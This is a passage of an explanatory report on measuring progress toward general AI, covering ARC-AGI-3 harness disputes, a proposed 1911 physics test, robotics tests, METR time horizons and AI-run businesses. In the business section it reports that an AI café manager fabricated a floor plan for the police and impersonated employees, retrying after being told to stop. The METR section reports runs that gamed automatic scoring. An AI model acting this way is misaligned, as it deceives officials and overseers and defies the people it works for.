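Astra also played efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Those figures come from a run with the harness that keeps the model's reasoning. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games, because it thought machines would need to explore more.

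The score counts the actions a learner takes but not the cost of running it. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. The score also leaves out how much text the model was trained on, which Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, scored nearly four times the previous record on that test but made a much smaller gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one familiar type of game before making a move, yet did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern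 fits training on games of the same genre, but the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra's results on a test like Witness would be useful.

### The model or the model with its software

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness before it released Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness dropped GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, and also dropped the oldest part of the record of a game once that record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them.

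OpenAI then turned on two settings, one that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old material instead of discarding it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models to work with these settings and uses the settings in its own products, so it argues that testing without them is a poor way to measure how the models perform in real use.

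Critics mostly object to how OpenAI presented Astra's result. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two models had used different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. It also quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who accuse OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. OpenAI does report the best score at any reasoning setting. The setting makes little difference with the harness that keeps reasoning, where Astra's six scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, but it matters much more with the standard harness, where they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

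With the standard harness, Astra scored higher with its private reasoning switched off (35.2%) than with it set to low (17.5%). A possible explanation is that this harness carries the model's visible reply forward to the next move but deletes its private reasoning. With private reasoning off, the model may do its thinking in the reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the standard harness partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

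ARC Prize also has good reason to be wary of harnesses in general. Researchers at Duke University built one for ARC-AGI-3 while they had access to only three of the games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. The 97.1% partly reflects the intelligence of the people who worked out which strategies to build in.

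In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are open to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. OpenAI's two settings seem to qualify. Anyone who pays for OpenAI's models can use them, and Google's model had an equivalent by December, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the harness as inaccessible to rival developers.

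This seems the right place to draw the line, since remembering one's own reasoning is not a trick for winning these games. Astra needed both a good model and good software to succeed. The settings alone can't explain most of its success, because Sol had them too and reached only 38.3%. The comparison is rough, since Sol played the public games, which ARC Prize now considers harder than the private ones.

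The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but an employer deciding whether to use Astra should care more about the 99.9% score, since the employer would be buying the model with its memory switched on. Anyone writing a forecasting question should specify the harness in advance, or at least state Chollet's rule.

ARC Prize does not treat Astra's score as proof of AGI, and says it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not be proof. It does call the result meaningful progress. When the benchmark was new, Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor. But even a perfect score on the benchmark's games does not show how a system would cope with tasks where nobody has defined what counts as winning.

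### General relativity from a 1911 library

ARC Prize plans to release its next benchmark in early 2027, focusing on what it calls the invention gap, or tasks that require new ideas. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has also proposed a test for this ability. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in November 1915.

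Much of the raw material for general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and realised in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no weight. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades earlier. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was drifting by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Nobody had combined these into a theory, and Einstein needed four more years and the help of his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, to do it.

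In an exam, someone has already written the question and knows that it has an answer. Even in ARC-AGI-3, the game signals when the player has finished a level. To discover general relativity, a system in 1911 would have to realise that gravity, falling people and curved geometry were connected, and keep working for a long time with no sign that its approach was right. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is also different, because a human stated the problem in 1859.

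The result would be easier to mark than those of most tests of originality. General relativity accounts for Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds of precession per century and predicts that the sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds. Einstein's 1911 paper predicted only about half that bending, so a system that repeated the literature of the time would get the wrong number.

Running the test would be much harder. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on. Researchers in Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a small language model, on about 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1913. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion, nearly 200 times as many. A model might therefore fail because it had too little training data, rather than because it couldn't produce new ideas. Failure would be weak evidence in any case, since almost no physicist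 alive in 1911 would have passed.

Later knowledge could also leak in. A scanned book may have the wrong date or a modern introduction. Developers would still have to teach the model to follow instructions and reason at length, and the examples would come from people or models with that later knowledge. The examiner would have to avoid hints as well, because asking for "a theory of gravity based on curved spacetime" reveals the hardest step.

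Even a small risk of leaks would matter, because genuine passes would be rare. If a system had a 1% chance of deriving the theory independently and a separate 1% chance of passing because of a leak, about half of all passes would be false. Testers could guard against this by repeating the experiment with other discoveries, such as asking a model trained on text up to 1924 to derive quantum mechanics, but each cut-off date would require training a new model from scratch.

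Those models would also differ from the ones companies sell. A system trained on a 1911 library would know nothing about spreadsheets, email or modern law. If it derived general relativity, that would be strong evidence that its developers' training methods can produce original thought, but an employer would still have to find out whether a model trained by the same methods on today's text could do the job.

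## Robotics tests

Unlike an exam or a test that asks a model to derive general relativity, a robotics test requires physical action. The model has to see a room through cameras, decide what to do, and move an arm or a whole body accurately enough to do it. If the robot fails, for example by dropping a cup, it can be hard to tell whether the cause was perception, planning or movement.

### Coffee, dishes and a model Ferrari

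The best-known robotics test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) dates it to 2007, when Wozniak predicted that robots would never be able to make a cup of coffee. He described a robot that walks into a strange house, goes the wrong way, turns back, finds the kitchen and looks for something that might be a coffee machine. The website Charcoal Design quotes this remark and objects that Wozniak treats the skill as the product of 20 years of learning, when anyone can find their way around a friend's house in seconds. That is a fair criticism of his explanation, but it also shows why the test is useful. People can manage in a new kitchen without practising there, and a robot that could do the same would have something close to the ability to handle novelty that François Chollet wanted to measure.

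Wozniak's remark left details of the test open, and a market on Manifold adds a few. The robot has to find the kitchen in a house it has never been in, pick out the right tools and ingredients, and make a cup of coffee. In November 2025, traders put the chance of a pass before 2029 at 56%. Anyone running the test would still have to decide how many houses to use, how long the robot may take and whether instant coffee counts.

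Household chores make similar tests, and some versions have more precise criteria. For example, the dishwashing clause in Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 bet, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, requires an error rate below 1% at close to human speed.

A robot building the model car in Metaculus' strong question can work at a well-lit bench with a kit that its developers have studied for years. But the task involves far more steps, and they are much more delicate than pouring water.

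### What building the car involves

The 312 T4 was Ferrari's Formula One car in 1979. Kits at 1:8 scale usually have hundreds of parts, with tiny screws holding many of them together. Building one combines several abilities:

| Part of the job | Example | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reading instructions | Turning a diagram into a series of actions | Thinking |
| Identifying parts | Telling two similar brackets apart | Vision, and the camera |
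| Fine manipulation | Starting a small screw straight | Hands and motor control |
| Error recovery | Noticing that a part is on backwards and taking it off again | Thinking and hands |
| Long sequencing | Remembering after ten hours which sections are finished | Thinking |

Under the rules copied on Manifold, the tester can give the system the best robotic hands available, but not the motor control software needed to use them. Most people wouldn't call motor control thinking.

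Results for Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, illustrate the difference. A humanoid robot running the system succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The same hands gripped and turned the bulb in both tasks, so the robot probably struggled to line up the thread, which takes good vision, touch and control. Nearly every step in building a model car requires similar alignment.

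Error recovery matters because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the kit takes 500 steps and the robot gets each one right 99.5% of the time. If it can't fix mistakes, its chance of building the car properly is about 8% (0.995 to the power of 500). If it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, the chance rises to about 78%. Without repairs, it would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time to do as well.

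No one seems to have publicly attempted the Ferrari test. In a well-known 2018 experiment on a similar task at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, two industrial robot arms assembled the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes. The researchers had worked out the order of the steps and programmed it in, so the robot did the fine manipulation but didn't have to interpret the assembly instructions.

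### The coffee test in pieces

In December 2025 philh, a blogger in London, tried the coffee test without a robot, an experiment described in *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*. philh followed instructions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sent it photographs along the way. Because a person did the physical work, most of the errors came from the model. Claude mistook a Thermos mug for a French press and cocoa powder for instant coffee. It settled for boiling water in a saucepan because it never asked to see the counter where the kettle was. philh eventually got a cup of coffee, but only by helping Claude.

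Readers repeated the experiment with other models. One reported that Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes, and another that GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes with one small slip. A third reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 failed badly. This reader pressed a button that wasn't the power button and was then advised to tell the espresso machine's owner that it was broken. These were single runs in different kitchens, so the results can't be used to rank the models. They suggest that some models can already do the reasoning the coffee test requires, at least in a tidy flat.

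A robot at the University of Edinburgh has done much of the physical part of the coffee test. The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges* describes an arm with seven joints that takes spoken instructions, searches for a mug and works out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms. It then measures out ground coffee, and a photograph in the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* shows it pouring from a kettle into a cup held by a person. However, the arm starts in the kitchen, so it doesn't have to find the room. Nobody seems to have run the whole test in a series of houses that the robot's developers had never seen.

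### Where robots stood in late 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its new model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, had worked on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the trial took place at plants in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order the line would need them. One model kept track of the job while another controlled the arms and hands.

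This is real factory work, and the robot had to cope with parts lying at any angle, but it is only one task. ifeng's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not publish the number of trials, the length of the run or the speed of the line. The number of trials matters because the robot's true success rate could be as low as 80% if it succeeded 24 times in 25, but is almost certainly above 94% if it succeeded 960 times in 1,000. A trial at a Siemens factory earlier in the year is easier to interpret. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens' Erlangen plant* (2026) reports 60 moves an hour for over eight hours, with more than 90% success. At that rate, somebody could still have to deal with nearly 50 failures in a shift.

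The Mercedes-Benz robot ran on models built for robotics. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested whether general language models could control a simulated humanoid themselves. The robot had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each of nine models got five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep any notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

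GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, and walking to a goal without disturbing any packages. Every other model also succeeded in every episode of the walking task. Astra succeeded in only 21 of the remaining 60 episodes.

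The models had the most trouble with grasping. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine together put only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts. Whenever a model moved a box to a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms instead of closing the fingers around it, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The perfect walking scores are less impressive than they look, because a separate controller kept the robot balanced.

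Robots' Last Exam, which appeared three days later, separates a model's reasoning from the limits of a robot's body more clearly. Sina's *具身操控双双封0* (2026) describes its simulated jobs, which include making milk tea, brewing coffee and working a till. In one mode, the model controls free-floating grippers and can put its camera anywhere. In the other, it controls a simulated robot with two arms and a limited reach. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Fable 5.2 completed five of 16 jobs with the floating grippers and Astra completed one. None of the nine models completed any jobs with the robot body.

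These jobs are much harder with a robot body, but even without one the best model failed at most of them. Fable 5.2 did better on separate steps that started from a prepared position, completing 46 of 80. At that rate, a job of four independent steps would succeed about one time in nine.

Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog, which Clark describes in *Import AI 466*, show how quickly the thinking part of robotics is improving. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do any of the tasks alone, and people working with Claude took 181 minutes to get through them all. In May 2026, Opus 4.7, working alone, did all but one in under ten minutes. The exception was putting a ball back where it had been before the robot hit it, which people had also found difficult.

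The robot dog could already walk, so most of the work was programming, which is what these models do best. Anthropic says it had made no concerted effort to improve the models' robotics skills, so the result is decent evidence that general training helps with robots. However, the test didn't require fine manipulation, such as lining up screws.

### One good run or a thousand ordinary ones

The strong question requires the system to assemble the car successfully only once. The developer chooses the room, the lighting and when to start filming, so viewers don't know whether the system would succeed under other conditions.

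Robots fail in new places for reasons that nobody thinks to test. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a Fauna Robotics robot that walked well on almost every surface, but not on one extremely high-friction carpet. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot beat the human world record for 100 metres. The robots stopped by crashing into a barrier, and one caught fire. A robot may have only the skill that its developers worked on, so a fast sprint doesn't show that it can also stop, as spectators would assume of a human sprinter.

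To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, testers would need 299 successes in a row. The startup Pantograph ran 160 trials on six robots in a day and a half, so 299 would take it nearly three days, all in the same lab. But making 299 cups of coffee in one kitchen is very little evidence that a robot can make coffee in another, so the number of houses matters more in the coffee test than the number of cups.

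Sunday, a company that makes household robots, has published one of the better reliability figures. Its robot folded clothes successfully 778 times across nine types of garment, a rate of 99.1%, which implies about seven failures. Sunday says its improvements carry over to homes the robot hasn't seen, and it planned to lend robots to families in the autumn. Use in those homes will test the robot better than any video, particularly if Sunday publishes the failures.

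The last few per cent of reliability can be slow to achieve. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% at Mercedes-Benz to be difficult. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many things. A robot tuned to pass a reliability test on one chore may therefore be less general than one that fails it.

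A robot with an excellent record over a huge number of trials can still fail in some situations. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's own analysis, its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure.

These facts are compatible because ordinary driving makes up nearly all of those miles, so a car can have an excellent average and still mishandle a closure that most drivers would recognise. The cars also share software, so a whole fleet can misread the same row of cones, whereas a human driver may get it right after the driver ahead gets it wrong. A good physical criterion would therefore need both an average and a search for unusual situations, like the search Shane Legg proposes for cognitive tasks. A regulator's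 decision, rather than the average, determined where the cars could operate.

### Whether the body should count

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and board games far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution. Animals have been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us despite being very complicated. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and we find it hard mainly because we aren't very good at it yet. Today's models also struggle more with physical skills because of their training data. The web contains trillions of words but hardly any record of physical details such as how firmly to hold a wet plate.

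The paradox has held up well. Clark reports that Claude Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours for a programming task that would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. But in a later test by Artificial Analysis, none of the nine models could get a simulated robot to load a washing machine.

If doing well in exams doesn't imply being able to handle objects, exam results can't replace a physical test. This is an argument for including a physical test in a definition of general AI, since a great deal of paid work, including that of cooks, builders, nurses and cleaners, consists of handling objects. Parada told WIRED that DeepMind is working towards "physical AGI", a robot that can do anything a human can.

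Physical tests may also expose gaps in common sense that written ones miss. In a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the testers added a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands, as Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷* reports. Any leading model could presumably have said in writing that one lifts a pot by its handles, but this one didn't use that knowledge until it was given the hint.

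Opponents of robotics tests can also cite Moravec's paradox. If physical skill is the last thing machines learn, a criterion that includes it will be met only after software has changed the world. In a 2022 discussion of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, one of the pair wrote that he would be "genuinely baffled" if anyone thought AGI could be imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes. A commenter replied that an AGI might be dictator of every country on earth and still be unable to wash them. Models have since become far better at mathematics than at washing dishes, which favours the commenter's view.

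General intelligence also doesn't seem to require working hands. A person who is paralysed from the neck down can be an outstanding lawyer or physicist. An AI system without hands can have people do physical tasks for it, as philh did for Claude for an afternoon and baristas do for the AI manager of the Stockholm café. A company could automate its planning, accounts and research while people kept doing the physical work.

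Robotics is therefore best left out of tests of general AI, if general AI means the ability to do cognitive tasks. Whether it belongs in tests for transformative AI depends on how the transformation happens. Software could speed up research in mathematics or computing without robots. But chemistry research requires physical lab work, and the world economy would struggle to grow by 20 or 30% a year if builders still put up houses at today's speed. Holden Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages route to transformative AI would also be very hard to complete without robots.

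The strong question combines two developments, and a separate forecasting question on robots would let people follow both. The model car clause also isn't a very good measure of physical work, because it sets no time limit or budget. A time limit matters because Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which makes it too slow for most jobs, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

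Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With better control software and the same model, it succeeded in all ten and typically took four minutes, using $12.72 of computing per attempt. If each of 500 steps in the Ferrari kit took as long as standing up one bottle, the car would take 11 hours and cost about $2,100. The real steps would be harder, but a robot could meet the clause even if it took a month and cost ten times as much, which would make it impractical for a factory.

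## Long tasks and open-ended projects

Exam questions are independent of each other and take a few minutes each, while a project at work can take weeks, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well AI handles longer work using the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, where length is the time skilled people take to do the task.

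### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains its current procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal and a result that a computer can score.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
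3. It runs the AI system six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
4. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has this formula:

P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same one Epoch AI uses in its index. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each halving of the task's length adds β to the number inside σ, so going from two hours to one raises that number as much as going from twenty hours to ten.

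A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes before METR enlarged its set of tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the last group. If the system succeeds half the time on those tasks, three attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 63%, provided that someone can tell which attempt worked.

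### A chart that outgrew its tasks

The newsletter Understanding AI gives the first five horizons in this table.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

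The last two dates are when METR's estimates came out. The figure for Astra is second-hand, from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which also reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. The estimate since 2023 had been 165 days with METR's older, smaller set of tasks.

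The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons are. METR treats its estimates of how long tasks take humans as exact, although some are based on only a few people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for that uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. But if the estimates were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

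METR can estimate the 50% point accurately only if the system fails plenty of tasks. Its January 2026 set had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more. METR acknowledged that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks. As a result, a handful of tasks can determine where the 50% point falls. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR later added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

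Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive to time. Paying three programmers $150 an hour to do one 40-hour task would cost $18,000, and some of them might fail. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

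### From 50% to 99% reliability

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR has no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether the trend holds at those success rates. The formula still gives an answer, and working it out shows how much depends on the formula.

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a METR estimate close to this for AI companies' internal models in early 2026. Shortening the task from 16 hours to three takes about 2.4 halvings and raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so β is 1.39 / 2.4, or about 0.57. The other rows use the same slope.

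| Chance of success | Odds | Halvings from 16 hours | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2.4 | 3 hours |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 5.1 | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 8.0 | 4 minutes |

On this curve, a system that completes two-day projects half the time is 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. If they do, and horizons double every four months, AI systems would take more than two and a half years to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time.

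These figures are only an illustration, because the bottom two rows come entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Both of the bottom rows fall in that range. If a four-minute task is about as hard for an AI as a 27-minute one, its success rates on the two should be about the same, not 99% and 95%.

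Faulty tasks would also make a 99% horizon hard to measure. If 2% of the scoring programs reject correct answers, a perfect system scores only 98%, so it has no 99% horizon. METR says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could change the result. An employer who needs 99% reliability would do better to test the system on the actual job than to extrapolate from METR's chart.

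### Cleaner than most work

METR warns that a time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean AI can do a day's work in any job, partly because horizons vary by subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

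The people METR times are also new to the project, while most employees already know the code, the customers and what went wrong last time. On some tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a 16-hour task on METR's scale might take an experienced employee only one to three hours.

Automatic scoring also overstates how well AI systems perform. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. About 38% of its attempts passed the automatic tests, but none was usable as it stood, often because documentation or proper tests were missing. In a later study, METR asked project maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The maintainers would have rejected about half, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring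 AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the METR paper of the same title.

Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had passed automatic scoring, because the AI system had obtained its score illegitimately. A firm that relied on the automatic score would have accepted those runs.

METR has tried to measure how much less messy its tasks are than ordinary work. A messy task has unclear goals, scattered information, other people involved or slow feedback. For the 2025 paper, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 such features, including whether a mistake is irreversible and whether the situation changes while the system is working. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. No task had more than eight features, but METR thought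 writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

Companies have begun to publish results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

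So the 50% horizon on this work was probably around two hours, when METR's chart was approaching a week. The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, and calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap is a difference in units, since OpenAI's researchers know their own code and METR's contractors don't, but even a factor of 18 would not explain all of the gap. Researchers' requests can also be vague or impossible, which Naam tried to allow for in the OpenAI figure.

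### Months of programming that a computer can check

AI systems do far better on some programming projects than METR's chart suggests. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a system must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the web. The system can run the original any number of times and compare the results with those of its own version. Clark reports that at least one run was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs, and that the best run scored over 99% for another four.

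One of these was the task that Claude Opus 4.7 finished in 14 hours, at a cost of $251. A programmer paid $150 an hour would cost $12,000 even at the low estimate of two 40-hour weeks. One perfect run doesn't show that the model is reliable, but at that price a firm could afford many attempts, and it would know which one had worked.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains why such software engineering (SWE) projects suit AI. The system writes a large set of tests, runs them, fixes whatever failed and repeats. It will still make poor decisions, but the next round of tests exposes many of them before they do much harm. Such tasks are also easy to train on.

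In March 2026, Redwood Research estimated that the 50% horizon was between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That was around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. In each of two large projects, AI agents produced what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. They needed one or two hours of written guidance at the start and occasional reminders to keep going, and their code was of low quality.

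In the same experiments, agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress on an AI research task that was also easy to check. The task involved improving something that experts had already optimised, and the agents kept making small adjustments instead of finding better ideas.

METR found something similar in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to beat a highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% they take off the time. The best two models achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The contest has a clear goal and results that are easy to measure, but nothing indicates which idea to try next, and even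 the human contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

### Projects without an answer key

Running a business can also be scored by profit, but profit arrives slowly and is little help in identifying which decision was wrong. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, has had them run businesses, first in simulation and then with real premises.

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, order stock and set prices, and its score is the money it has at the end. According to Wiblin, models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. Andon Labs thinks a good human player could make over $60,000. The models respond to events but rarely work out which strategy would earn the most.

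Some of that gap has little to do with running a real business. The best strategy is apparently to persuade suppliers to sell their stock for almost nothing and to stock only high-margin items such as family-size bags of Doritos, which few real suppliers or customers would tolerate for long. Some newer models also score lower because their developers trained them to behave more ethically, so they avoid the ruthless tactics that win, though an employer might well prefer them for that reason.

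The AI Village gives models real-world goals to pursue alone or in teams. By July 2026, the models had raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment and attracted 98 subscribers to a newsletter. They also organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Earlier models often forgot what they were doing, and people had to step in. Later models stay on track but spend too long planning. This record is hard to judge without a comparison group of people who had the same goals and restrictions, though Wiblin considers it unimpressive.

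Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco has an AI manager called Luna, which runs on Claude. Luna handles daily operations acceptably, though it has trouble with scheduling and once ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the extras on sale. It does almost no long-term strategic planning. In about three months, the shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of the rent.

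Mona, the manager of the Stockholm café, arranged the electricity and broadband, applied to the police for outdoor seating and supervised two baristas through Slack. But it made up the floor plan in the seating application. It also posed as an Andon Labs employee to seek an alcohol licence and, when told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. It bought 120 eggs although the café could not cook them, and it sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food.

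The café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries in its first two months, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. At that rate the money would have lasted about another week. The café was still open in November, so Andon Labs has presumably put in more money.

The losses are weak evidence about the AI managers, since there is only one shop and one café, and neither can be compared with a similar human-run business. The individual mistakes are more informative, because a new human manager would be unlikely to invent a floor plan for the police or impersonate a colleague twice. The fact that both businesses function at all is also informative, and Wiblin counts it as a partial success.

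### Whether the gap is closing

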